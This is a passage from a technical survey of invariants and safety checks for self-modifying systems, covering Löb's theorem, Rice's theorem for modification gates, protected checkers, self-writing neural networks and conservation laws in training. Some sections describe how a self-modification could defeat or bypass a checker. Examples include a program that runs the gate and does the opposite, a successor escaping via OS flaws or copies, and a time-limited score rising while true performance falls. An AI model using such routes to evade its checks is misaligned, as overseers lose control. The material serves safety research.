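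The agent could instead check in advance every action the successor might take, but a more capable successor is usually built for situations the agent has not worked through. The agent could also build a successor with weaker axioms, since stronger axioms can often prove weaker ones sound. Each generation would then be logically weaker than the last, which is a poor design for a system that is supposed to keep improving. Zhang and colleagues mention probabilistic reflection as a partial way around the problem, and their own construction requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

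The Gödel machine looks vulnerable to this as well. If a rewrite includes a new proof searcher, proving the target theorem requires showing that the new searcher's later rewrites will not be harmful. The natural argument is that whatever the new searcher proves is true, but the machine can't prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true. The optimality theorem is unaffected because it concerns only rewrites for which a proof exists, though there may be fewer of these than one would hope.

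Milawa avoids the difficulty because its fidelity claim is weaker. It has the form

$$\text{new checker accepts a proof of } \varphi \;\rightarrow\; \Box\varphi$$

where $\Box$ now means provability in the original checker. The conclusion is that a proof of $\varphi$ exists, not that $\varphi$ is true. Milawa never has to prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so Löb's theorem does not apply. HOL4 does prove it about Milawa, but HOL4 is a separate and more powerful system. It can't prove the same thing about itself, so at some point we have to trust a logic without a proof from within.

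The new checkers can't prove anything that the original one couldn't. *Milawa*, Davis's short overview of the project, describes the later checkers as accepting only the same formulas as the first. They make proofs shorter, which matters a great deal in practice. This limit on what they can prove is fine for a theorem prover. An agent could use the same approach if it only had to guarantee that its successors would never act on a claim that the original axioms could not prove. The designers would still have to decide whether those axioms are true of the world.

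Bukatin argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid too much attention to the Löbian obstacle, and that this kept them from finding stronger positive results about self-modifying systems. In his view, the obstacle is one of several reasons why formal proofs can never be absolutely reliable. He cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, where he says the people running the verification made errors that invalidated its guarantees.

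I think Bukatin is right about the priorities, but the Löbian obstacle differs from the other problems on his list. A bad model or a bug in the checker makes a finished proof less trustworthy, whereas the obstacle stops the agent from finding a proof. An agent that obeys its rule will refuse to build a good successor, which is frustrating but not dangerous unless designers respond by relaxing the rule. Milawa is some evidence for Bukatin's view, because it shows that proving something narrower can give useful results about self-modification.

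### Rice's theorem and the limits of gates

A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed modification. In Milawa and the Gödel machine, the gate checks a proof supplied with the proposal. One might prefer a gate that decides whether the new program is good by examining the program alone.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules this out in general. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no procedure can always halt and correctly decide which programs have it. One such property is "outputs 1 on input 0". A procedure can still decide the question for many particular programs. Properties of the text, such as "contains fewer than a thousand lines", are easy to decide.

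*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to systems that modify themselves. It treats an agent $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$ as programs, each of which scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate $V(p, q)$ must always halt with a decision to accept or reject $q$. It is sound if it never accepts a replacement that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The paper's main theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete.

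The proof constructs a replacement that defeats the gate. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and let $q$ do the following on input 0:

- run $V(p, q)$, the gate's decision about $q$ itself
- if the gate accepts, output 0
- if the gate rejects, output 1

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs like $q$, which refer to their own code, exist.

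The argument assumes that the gate is a computable procedure that always halts, and that candidates are arbitrary programs, which can contain a copy of the gate. It works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and gives at least two programs different, comparable scores. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They also show that a weaker goal is impossible, namely a search procedure that reads the proposal generator's code and returns one improvement whenever the generator offers any. The impossibility also holds for a gate that makes random choices, if it must be right with probability at least two-thirds on every input.

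Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find a program that defeats the gate, but such a program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because a human is not a fixed computable procedure in this model, but the human could still judge incorrectly.

The theorem is a limited result, because soundness is enough to maintain an invariant, and even a gate that rejects everything is sound. A gate's usefulness also depends on how many good modifications it must reject. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that accepts only proposals with valid proofs, as the Gödel machine does, misses infinitely many improvements. A procedure can list everything such a gate accepts by going through all possible proofs, but no procedure can list all the true improvements, because that would require confirming that some programs run forever. Milawa has a similar limitation, since it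 rejects a good checker if nobody has proved the fidelity claim.

Another solution is to restrict what the gate has to judge. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and check whether it outputs 1. The program $q$ no longer causes a problem, because the gate takes more than $T$ steps to run, so $q$ cannot finish running a copy of it in time. This gate is both sound and complete, but only for the time-limited score.

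Moser and colleagues then show how the time-limited score can be misleading. In their example, the first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to finish within the limit. Each new version solves one more task quickly but no longer solves another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
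| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, but the true score halves. This happens without anyone trying to trick the gate and without any program referring to itself. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here. They leave open how well this works if the system adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

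Rice's theorem is often less relevant to neural networks than it sounds. A single pass through a network of fixed size always finishes, and a computer stores the weights and inputs with finite precision, so in principle one could check a property by trying every input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, but cleverer methods may need much less computation. Rice's theorem matters more for an agent that uses a network to write and run arbitrary programs.

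### Invariants stored in rewritable code

Zhang and colleagues prove a corollary that when a system can rewrite all of its code, no safety rule written into that code is unconditionally safe, and that unconditional protection requires a boundary outside the program. This sounds plausible, but how much it establishes depends on what "can rewrite" means.

One self-improving program contains a full description of itself. At each step, it reads its own source code and simulates it for a limited time. Its evaluator then assesses the result, and its modification operator writes a successor, which the program outputs. The program also has space for arbitrary data.

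The corollary rests on a theorem that such a program can reach any source code. In the proof, the modification operator goes through every possible content of the spare space, shortest first, while the evaluator accepts everything. Eventually the spare space contains the desired source code, and the program outputs that code as its successor. The program can also replace the central code that runs the process. It copies the new version into the spare space, transfers control to it, and overwrites the old one. Since every region can change, the program can also change the safety rule and the evaluator that was supposed to protect it.

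The theorem depends heavily on the accept-everything evaluator. A particular program has its own evaluator and modification operator, which together determine what it does next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter evaluator limits the path the system actually takes but not what it could reach in principle. So the theorem shows that some choice of evaluator and operator would lead a program to overwrite the rule, but not that a program with a strict evaluator would ever do so.

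An evaluator can reject any successor that changes the safety rule, the evaluator itself or the code that calls it. These are properties of the program's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the evaluator from checking them. If the evaluator works correctly and every successor must pass it, the rule stays in place by induction. Myreen's code generator is a similar real example, since it has no outside barrier and only the proof protects it.

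The corollary rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible evaluator, but I don't think it rules out internal invariants in the ordinary sense of properties that remain true on every actual run. The lack of such a guarantee matters because evaluators have bugs. If an internal evaluator mistakenly accepts a successor that removes the evaluator, nothing checks any later successor.

A protected checker removes the premise that every region is rewritable. The checker sits in a region $C$ that the system cannot write to, and $M$ is the rest of the system. A step may replace $M$ with $M'$ only if $C$ accepts $M'$. The proof's first step, installing an evaluator that accepts everything, is no longer possible because the system cannot overwrite the real one. Every adopted version has therefore passed the same checker, as with a fixed set of tests that an agent cannot edit. If the checker is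 sound and the first version met the specification, every later version meets it too.

A mistake is also less serious than with an internal evaluator, because even if a faulty checker accepts a bad version, the next proposal still has to pass the checker. This holds only if the bad version cannot bypass the checker, such as by exploiting a flaw in the operating system or starting a copy of itself elsewhere.

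Milawa's proof checker can be replaced, but the command loop that requires a proof of the fidelity claim stays fixed. The Gödel machine protects only its clock and its inputs, so a proved rewrite can remove the requirement for further proofs. Zhang and colleagues say that their corollary also applies to the Gödel machine.

They also conclude that human and institutional oversight is at present the only natural boundary of this kind. That doesn't follow from the corollary, which only requires that the program have no write access. Read-only memory or a separate computer would satisfy this. Lüth and colleagues, for example, use separate hardware for their verifier. There may be other good reasons to want a human in the loop, especially when nobody can write down the specification.

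A system that cannot change its checker may still be able to read it or learn to predict its decisions. The program $q$ from the previous argument leaves the gate unchanged, runs a copy of it, and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. A protected checker therefore still needs a specification it can check, either because each modification comes with a proof or because the checker considers only certain kinds of modification.

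## Neural networks that write their own weights

The Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile before making it. Some neural networks instead change their own weights at every step without checking each change, so any invariant has to come from the form of the update rule.

A self-referential network's outputs determine how its own weights change, including the weights that produce later changes. In ordinary training, a separate program computes the gradient and adjusts the weights. Schmidhuber described a self-referential network in 1993 and called its weights a self-referential weight matrix.

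A network has far fewer outputs than weights, which makes it hard for the network to write its own weights. For example, 100 neurons that are all connected to each other have 10,000 weights but produce only 100 numbers per step. According to *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2017), Schmidhuber's network therefore had to encode the address of a weight in real numbers, which made it very sensitive to small errors. If an output of 0.37 means row 3, column 7, an error of 0.01 can redirect the change to column 8. A little noise can thus turn a harmless change into a change to a weight that an invariant depends on.

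*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by using outer products. Multiplying a column of 100 numbers by a row of 100 numbers gives a table of 10,000, so two short vectors can specify a change to every weight, though only a change of this form. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same design and explains that training sets only the layer's initial matrix. That matrix and the inputs determine all later matrices. Irie and colleagues found few if any practical studies of self-referential networks since the 1990s. Their own network performed competitively at learning from a few examples and at playing procedurally generated games.

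### Passing whole matrices between neurons

Bukatin and collaborators removed the mismatch more directly, by letting a single neuron output a matrix. Their dataflow matrix machines generalise recurrent networks, in which neurons' outputs feed back as inputs. The signals between neurons can be numbers, vectors, matrices or anything else that allows weighted sums. One neuron, called Self, outputs a matrix of the same shape as the network's weight matrix, and the network uses that matrix as its weights in the next step. Self receives its previous output through a connection of weight 1 and adds the updates from other neurons to it.

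Bukatin (2017), in *Self-modifying Dynamical Systems*, gives the equations for a lightweight version. It has $M$ inputs, $X^1$ to $X^M$, and $N$ outputs, $Y^1$ to $Y^N$, and each of these is itself an $M \times N$ matrix. Self's output $Y^1_t$ is the current weight matrix, also called $A$, with entries $a_{i,j}$. A step computes the inputs from the old outputs, and then the new outputs from the inputs:

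$$X^i_{t+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{i,j}\, Y^j_t, \qquad Y^j_{t+1} = f^j\big(X^1_{t+1}, \dots, X^M_{t+1}\big)$$

The functions $f^j$ are fixed. Self's function adds its two inputs, so $f^1 = X^1 + X^2$. If row 1 of $A$ is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, then $X^1$ is just the old matrix, and

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{2,j}\, Y^j_t.$$

Row 2 therefore determines which updates Self adds and how much of each. Since row 2 is part of $A$, an update can change which update comes next.

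Bukatin's example has three further neurons, which always output the same matrices $U^2$, $U^3$ and $U^4$. Only row 2 of these matrices matters:

| Row 2 of $A$ | Update that Self adds | Row 2 of the update | New row 2 of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | $U^2$ | (0, −1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | $U^3$ | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | $U^4$ | (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |

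Bukatin points out the invariant that row 2 always contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The 1 moves along the row and returns to where it started, which Bukatin calls a circular wave. Row 1 never changes, because row 1 of every update is zero.

That invariant is true but not inductive. If the 1 were in column 1, Self would add $A$ to itself, and row 2 would become $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. We have to add the conditions that the 1 is in column 2, 3 or 4 and that row 1 is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The table above is then a complete proof of the strengthened invariant.

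### What the experiments showed

Bukatin and Anthony report that computer experiments confirmed the wave. A later technical report, *Dataflow matrix machines* (2018), describes two more series of experiments.

In one series, the experimenters edited a running network. They connected Self to a neuron that receives messages from outside, so that any matrix they sent was added to the weights. They first sent a 1 for a single entry, which created a connection from the receiving neuron to a neuron meant to hold an image. Then they sent an image along the new connection. Bukatin later noted that a network need not apply such requests automatically, though the simplest version does. In that version, anyone who can send a message can change the row that Self depends on.

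In the other series, the networks started from random matrices. A significant fraction of the runs developed bistable patterns, although the report does not give the number of runs. According to the report, there was no theoretical understanding of this. By 2024 Bukatin still could not say what these networks were preserving, or whether they would preserve it indefinitely.

In the random runs, the program divides every output matrix by its largest absolute entry, so every weight stays between −1 and 1 whatever the network does. This rules out the runaway growth that could otherwise end a run.

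### Keeping column sums constant

Linear invariants are a good place to start, since they worked for Petri nets. The following example is an illustration made for this text. Suppose part of a network's weight matrix is $W$, and Self repeatedly adds the update $D$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + D = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 2 \\ 2.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

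The columns of $W$ sum to 4 and 6. The columns of $D$ sum to zero, so the sums are still 4 and 6 after one update, or after any number of them. Any weighted combination of such updates also has columns that sum to zero. The invariant therefore doesn't depend on which updates the network applies or in what amounts. (Gradient descent also conserves certain quantities, for different reasons.)

Each column lists the weights on one neuron's outgoing connections, so the invariant fixes each neuron's total outgoing weight. This does little to constrain the network's behaviour, since the first column could change from $(1, 3)$ to $(-100, 104)$ without violating the invariant.

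There is also a gap in the argument, which assumes that Self adds the update to exactly one copy of the old matrix. The weight of 1 that makes this true is itself an entry of the matrix. Here is a complete matrix for a network with Self and one update neuron, with $W$ as its last two rows, and an update $D'$ that also changes row 1:

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

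The columns of $D'$ sum to zero, as required, but the column sums of $A$ do not stay at 5 and 7:

| Steps | Weight on the old matrix ($a_{1,1}$) | Column sums of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 and 7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 and 7 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 7.5 and 10.5 |
| 3 | 8.31 | 20.6 and 28.9 |

The sums are still correct after one step, so a test of a single update would pass. But Self now keeps 1.5 copies of the old matrix instead of one, and the sums grow quickly from then on.

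Excluding row 1 from all updates fixes this case, but $a_{2,1}$ must also stay 0. If an update makes it 0.5, $X^2$ contains half of the old matrix, and Self adds that half as well. The inductive invariant is therefore that row 1 is $(1, 0)$, $a_{2,1}$ is 0 and the column sums are 5 and 7. It holds if every update has zeros in row 1 and in the first entry of row 2, and columns that sum to zero. The same situation arose in the Petri net whose total was constant only if place K held exactly one token.

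A designer could instead build the protection into Self's function $f^1$, which no update can alter because it is outside the matrix. Before adding $X^2$, the function would set row 1 of $X^2$ to zero, then subtract from each entry in the other rows the average of those rows' entries in the same column. The matrix's row 1 and column sums would then stay constant whatever update the other neurons produced. This works like a protected checker, except that it corrects a bad update instead of rejecting it.

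### Checking the sums at run time

A run-time check could store the initial column sums outside the network, recompute them after every step and raise an alarm if they differ by more than a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers. For example, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 have no exact binary form, and their stored values add up to about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ instead of zero.

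To choose a tolerance, suppose a column has 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, stored as 64-bit numbers. Rounding changes each weight by at most about $10^{-16}$ per step, and so the column sum by at most about $10^{-13}$. Including rounding in the updates, the total error after a million steps is at most a few times $10^{-7}$. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ would avoid false alarms and still catch the failure in the table at step 2.

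The check should compare the sums with their initial values, not with their values at the previous step. If a fault adds $10^{-7}$ to a column at every step, comparing with the initial value detects it after about ten steps, while comparing with the previous step never does.

Row 1 needs no tolerance, because computers store 0 and 1 exactly. Checking it would catch the fault at step 1, before the sums have changed, so rollback would lose only one step of work.

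The worst-case error is much larger in the 16-bit formats that many neural networks use. In the common half-precision format, it is about 0.5 for the same column in a single step. Rounding errors partly cancel, so the typical error is much smaller, but a tolerance that rules out false alarms would be too loose to be useful.

### Approximate invariants and gradual changes

Most of the invariants people want are much less tidy than a column sum. In the 2024 paper, Bukatin argues that a self-improving system has to keep discovering and refining its invariants, together with everyone affected, including humans and other AI systems. He expects many invariants to be approximate, partly because a system can't satisfy an invariant before anyone has formulated it and is unlikely to satisfy it exactly straight afterwards, and partly because satisfying an invariant is often a matter of degree.

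If people can revise the invariants, the revision process needs invariants too. Otherwise a system could meet any requirement by weakening it. Bukatin recognises this and says that the process should be fair and stay fair, but he leaves open what "fair" means.

His more concrete proposals are to introduce changes slowly. A network could give a new connection a very small weight and increase it as confidence grows, or scale down the output of a new component at first. Ordinary software could run a new component at a slow clock rate, or install it in only a few copies of the system while keeping some older copies unchanged.

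None of these proposals has experimental support in the paper. Bukatin calls the benefit of gradual change a conjecture and describes the text as a sketch of a future research programme. The experiments with waves, random starts and live edits did not test whether gradual changes make invariants easier to keep. He also suggests taking an ordinary program whose loops have known invariants, rewriting the loops as self-modifications of a dataflow matrix machine, and seeing what happens to the invariants. He says his group has not tried this, though it seems to require fairly little work.

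The column-sum example shows a weakness in the proposal about small weights. Suppose a new connection raises the weight on the old matrix from 1 to 1.01. If nothing else changes that weight, one step has almost no effect, but 100 steps multiply the column sums by 2.7 and 1,000 steps by about 21,000. The growth would be even faster in the network above, because the weight is part of the matrix that it multiplies. A small weight has a small effect over a fixed number of steps, but feedback can make the effect arbitrarily large over a longer run. Gradual introduction helps only if someone watches the system for long enough at each stage, or can prove that the feedback does not amplify the change.

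### Hope and VisionHOPE

Researchers have recently returned to self-modifying networks in much larger experiments. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced Hope, an architecture that combines a sequence model that learns its own update algorithm with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals, so that some adapt quickly and others hold more persistent knowledge.

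Each block's weights in this chain stay constant between its scheduled updates, which is an exact but modest invariant. Behrouz and colleagues argue for a more useful property, that knowledge lost from one block may survive in another and return to the first. They report promising results on tests of continual learning, such as learning a new language. Such recovery would make forgetting less likely but would not rule it out.

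Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted the self-modifying part of Hope to images, and they did prove an invariant. Their network scans an image piece by piece and updates five memories as it goes. One memory stores content, two produce the keys and values used in updates, and the last two set the learning rate and how much to retain. All five follow the same rule:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top - \eta_t (k_t - v_t)\, k_t^\top\big)$$

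Here $M$ is any of the memories, $I$ is the identity matrix, $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ is the value, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction to retain. The memories themselves produce $k_t$, $v_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the current piece of the image, so a bad update can lead to worse ones.

The danger is easiest to see when each memory is a single number. If $k = 1$, $v = -1$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the bracket is $0.9 - 1 - 2 = -2.1$, so every memory more than doubles in size in one step. Peng and colleagues show that the original rule gives no general guarantee against this.

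They solve this by limiting the learning rate. They scale each key to a length of at most 1, then keep $\eta$ below $(1-\alpha)/\lVert k - v \rVert$ and no higher than $2\alpha/\lVert k \rVert^2$. In the example the limits are 0.05 and 1.8, so $\eta$ is just under 0.05, the bracket is about $0.9 - 0.05 - 0.1 = 0.75$, and the memories now shrink.

The proof splits the bracket into two terms. The limit of $2\alpha/\lVert k \rVert^2$ ensures that the first, $\alpha I - \eta k k^\top$, multiplies the length of any vector by at most $\alpha$. The other limit ensures that the second multiplies it by less than $1 - \alpha$. Together they multiply it by less than 1, so the norm of any memory (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never increases during the scan.

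This bound holds for every possible image, unlike the invariant of the one-weight learner, which failed when the target changed, because VisionHOPE recalculates the limits for each piece of the image. It applies them with fixed code that the memories cannot change, just as no update could change a correction built into Self's function. To save time, the network in practice computes the key, value, learning rate and retention from the memories as they were at the start of each row or column of the image. Peng and colleagues prove the same bound for that version.

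They also tested removing each limit. Without the limit that depends on $k - v$, training broke down early with numerical errors. Removing the other limit left accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark at 82.3%, probably because that limit very rarely takes effect. The proof still needs it. When they let only the content memory change during an image and froze the other four, accuracy fell to 81.7%, so learning how to learn within an image added 0.6 percentage points in this model.

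The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The program sets both limits slightly lower than the theorem requires to leave room for rounding, which is sensible but doesn't prove that the result holds for the rounded computation. The theorem also covers only memories that are matrices, whereas those in the original Hope are small multi-layer networks. It concerns the size of the memories, not whether the network labels an image correctly, so a memory that had faded to zero would satisfy it.

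Fading is a drawback of this invariant. A memory's norm can never increase during a scan, so once it shrinks, it stays smaller until the next image, when all five memories return to their trained starting values. A network meant to keep learning for months without such resets would need a rule that lets its memories grow again, and a different proof that they don't grow without limit.

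## Quantities that gradient training leaves unchanged

Peng and colleagues kept VisionHOPE's memories bounded by adding limits to its update rule. Ordinary gradient training also has invariants, even without such additions. They follow from the network's structure and hold for any training data, but most are exact only for an idealised kind of training.

### Two weights

The idealisation is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights move continuously, and their velocity is minus the gradient:

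$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla L(W)$$

Take a network that multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $a$, and train it to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. If we write $r = ab - 1$ for the error, the gradient is $rb$ for $a$ and $ra$ for $b$. Under gradient flow, therefore,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2 - b^2\right) = 2a(-rb) - 2b(-ra) = 0.$$

The two terms cancel whatever $r$ is, so $a^2 - b^2$ would also stay constant if the target were 7 or if the target changed halfway through training. Starting from $a = 2$ and $b = 0.25$, the weights move along the curve $a^2 - b^2 = 3.9375$ until $ab = 1$.

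Real training takes finite steps. One step replaces $a$ with $a - \eta rb$ and $b$ with $b - \eta ra$. When we square and subtract, the terms in $\eta$ cancel as before, but the terms in $\eta^2$ remain:

$$(a - \eta rb)^2 - (b - \eta ra)^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)(a^2 - b^2)$$

In the example, $r = -0.5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 2.0125 and 0.35, and the difference of squares falls from 3.9375 to 3.92765625, which is 0.9975 times its previous value.

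Later steps change the difference less, because the error shrinks. By the time $ab$ reaches 1, the difference is about 3.92, or 0.4% below where it started. With a learning rate of 0.01, training needs about ten times as many steps, but the total drift is about 0.03%. With a learning rate of 1, the law doesn't hold even approximately, since the difference goes from 3.94 to 2.95 to −5.15 in two steps.

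### Whole layers

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved the same kind of law for deep networks in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Under gradient flow, the sum of the squared weights coming into such a unit, minus the sum of the squared weights going out, stays constant. If the incoming weights start at 3 and 4 and the outgoing ones at 1 and 2, the difference is $25 - 5 = 20$ throughout training.

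Summing over the units in a layer shows that the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers stays constant during training. This also holds for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image. If there is no non-linear function between two layers, the whole matrix $W_1 W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ stays constant.

These laws help to explain why training doesn't drive the layers to extremely different sizes. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a million and dividing the next by a million leaves the outputs unchanged, so the loss doesn't penalize such extremes. But if the layers all start small, the laws keep them at similar sizes. Du and colleagues used this to prove a result about training in finite steps, for a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a given matrix. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, then with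 high probability the imbalance between the layers stays within a chosen tolerance and training ends close to the best solution.

They also trained a three-layer ReLU network for 10,000 steps. The total squared weights of each layer grew to about 43, while the differences between neighbouring layers stayed within 0.14. The paper's final values include 42.90 and 43.76, which differ by 0.86, so one of them may be a misprint. In a second run, the first layer started about ten times as large as the second. The difference stayed at roughly 9, but both layers grew, so by the end the first was only 1.2 times as large.

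### Symmetries of the loss

Replacing $(a, b)$ with $(ca, b/c)$ leaves $ab$, and therefore the loss, unchanged. For $c$ slightly above 1, this moves the weights in the direction $(a, -b)$. The loss does not change in that direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to it, and so is the motion under gradient flow. Because $a^2 - b^2$ rises fastest in the direction $(a, -b)$, motion perpendicular to it leaves $a^2 - b^2$ unchanged. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives the corresponding conservation law for whole layers in the same way.

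The argument resembles Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy and momentum. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, identified three symmetries that are common in modern networks:

| Change that leaves the loss the same | Where it occurs | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to a set of weights | Weights just before a softmax | Their sum |
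| Multiply a set of weights by a positive number | Weights just before batch normalisation | The sum of their squares |
| Multiply one set by a positive number and divide another by it | Weights into and out of a ReLU unit | The difference between their sums of squares |

A softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Each column of the gradient for the last weight matrix therefore sums to zero, so training keeps the sum of each column of that matrix exactly constant, even with finite steps. The column-sum example for self-modifying networks has the same invariant, but there the designer has to restrict the updates to preserve it.

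Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values across a batch to a standard spread, which cancels any change in the overall size of the unit's weights. The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weight vector. Gradient flow keeps the vector's length constant, but by Pythagoras' theorem every finite step makes it slightly longer.

Some symmetries give no conserved quantity under gradient flow. In a linear network, we can rotate the hidden units among themselves and undo the rotation in the next layer. For this symmetry, the argument above would need a quantity that rises fastest in the direction of rotation, but no quantity can keep rising all the way round a circle.

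### Counting the laws

Deriving conservation laws from known symmetries doesn't show whether other laws exist. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) found a way to count all the laws. By their definition, a conserved quantity must stay constant for any starting weights and any data. They count only independent laws, so the square of $a^2 - b^2$ doesn't count as a second one.

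A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight weights. At a typical point in weight space, the gradients that different datasets could produce span four of the eight dimensions. A conserved quantity must not change in any of these directions, so there can be at most four independent conserved quantities.

But this count leaves out directions that the weights can move in only by combining gradient directions. A car can't move sideways, yet a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space by alternating between moving and steering. Similarly, following one gradient direction, then another, then reversing both can move the weights in a direction that no single gradient allows. An operation called the Lie bracket computes these extra directions. Marcotte and colleagues keep adding them until no new ones appear, then subtract the resulting dimension from the number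 of weights to count the laws. In this example the brackets add one direction, so there are $8 - 5 = 3$ laws. The network has four independent symmetries, three that stretch the hidden units and one that rotates them, and the rotation has no corresponding law.

The known conservation laws have been proved complete for two-layer linear networks, under a mild condition on the weights, and for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. For deeper networks, computer checks of small examples found no further laws.

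Because this set of laws is complete, we know that it constrains a network very little. A two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 101,000 weights but only 100 laws. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that augmenting the data, for example with rotated copies, sometimes creates extra conserved quantities when the loss is the mean squared error. These would no longer be conserved if the network were trained on arbitrary data from users.

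*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) extends the theory to residual networks and transformers. A residual block adds its input to its output through a skip connection, and the paper proves that the block has the same conservation laws as it would without the connection. In residual convolutional networks, no law links the last layer of one block to the first layer of the next, because the skip connection adds a signal that bypasses the last layer, so rescaling the two layers in opposite ways no longer cancels out.

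They also found all the laws of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. Attention uses products of weight matrices, so it has symmetries like those of a linear network. For layers with several attention heads, they found some laws but left open whether there are more. Under suitable assumptions, training with small random batches approximately preserves the laws, with an error bound proportional to the square of the step size. Their experiments illustrate this scaling.

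### Weight decay, momentum and Adam

Practical training differs from gradient flow in more than step size. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, to discourage large weights. In the two-weight example with decay strength $\lambda$, the difference of squares shrinks at a known rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2 - b^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(a^2 - b^2\right)$$

With weight decay, $e^{2\lambda t}(a^2 - b^2)$ is constant instead of $a^2 - b^2$. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, every conservation law with weight decay comes from rescaling a law without it in this way.

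Kunin and colleagues derived equations that account for both weight decay and finite steps, and tested them on VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They trained it for 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet dataset with a learning rate of 0.1, and report that the predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. With batch normalisation, the equations cover 12,751 combinations of weights. However, they can forecast only the softmax sums from the start of training. The other predictions use gradient sizes measured during training, so their agreement with the measured curves is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would be.

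Momentum disturbs these quantities more, because it makes each step depend on a running average of past gradients, which gives the weights a velocity. Tanaka and Kunin (2021) emphasise in *Noether's Learning Dynamics* that a symmetry of the loss is then not enough to guarantee a conserved quantity. The transformation must also preserve kinetic energy, which rotations do but stretches do not.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024), in *Keep the Momentum*, worked out how momentum changes the conservation laws. A two-layer ReLU network with $r$ hidden units goes from $r$ laws to none. A linear network with sufficiently few hidden units goes from $r(r+1)/2$ laws to $r(r-1)/2$, so ten hidden units have 45 laws instead of 55. The 45 are new laws that come from rotations, and they replace the 55 that came from stretches. The new conserved quantities resemble angular momentum multiplied by a factor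 that grows with time. Without that factor they would fade, because momentum methods include friction. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) points out that this happens even without weight decay.

Momentum leaves the softmax sums unchanged, because an average of gradients that sum to zero also sums to zero. But when Kunin and colleagues combined weight decay with very strong momentum, the sums oscillated, as their equations predicted, instead of decaying smoothly.

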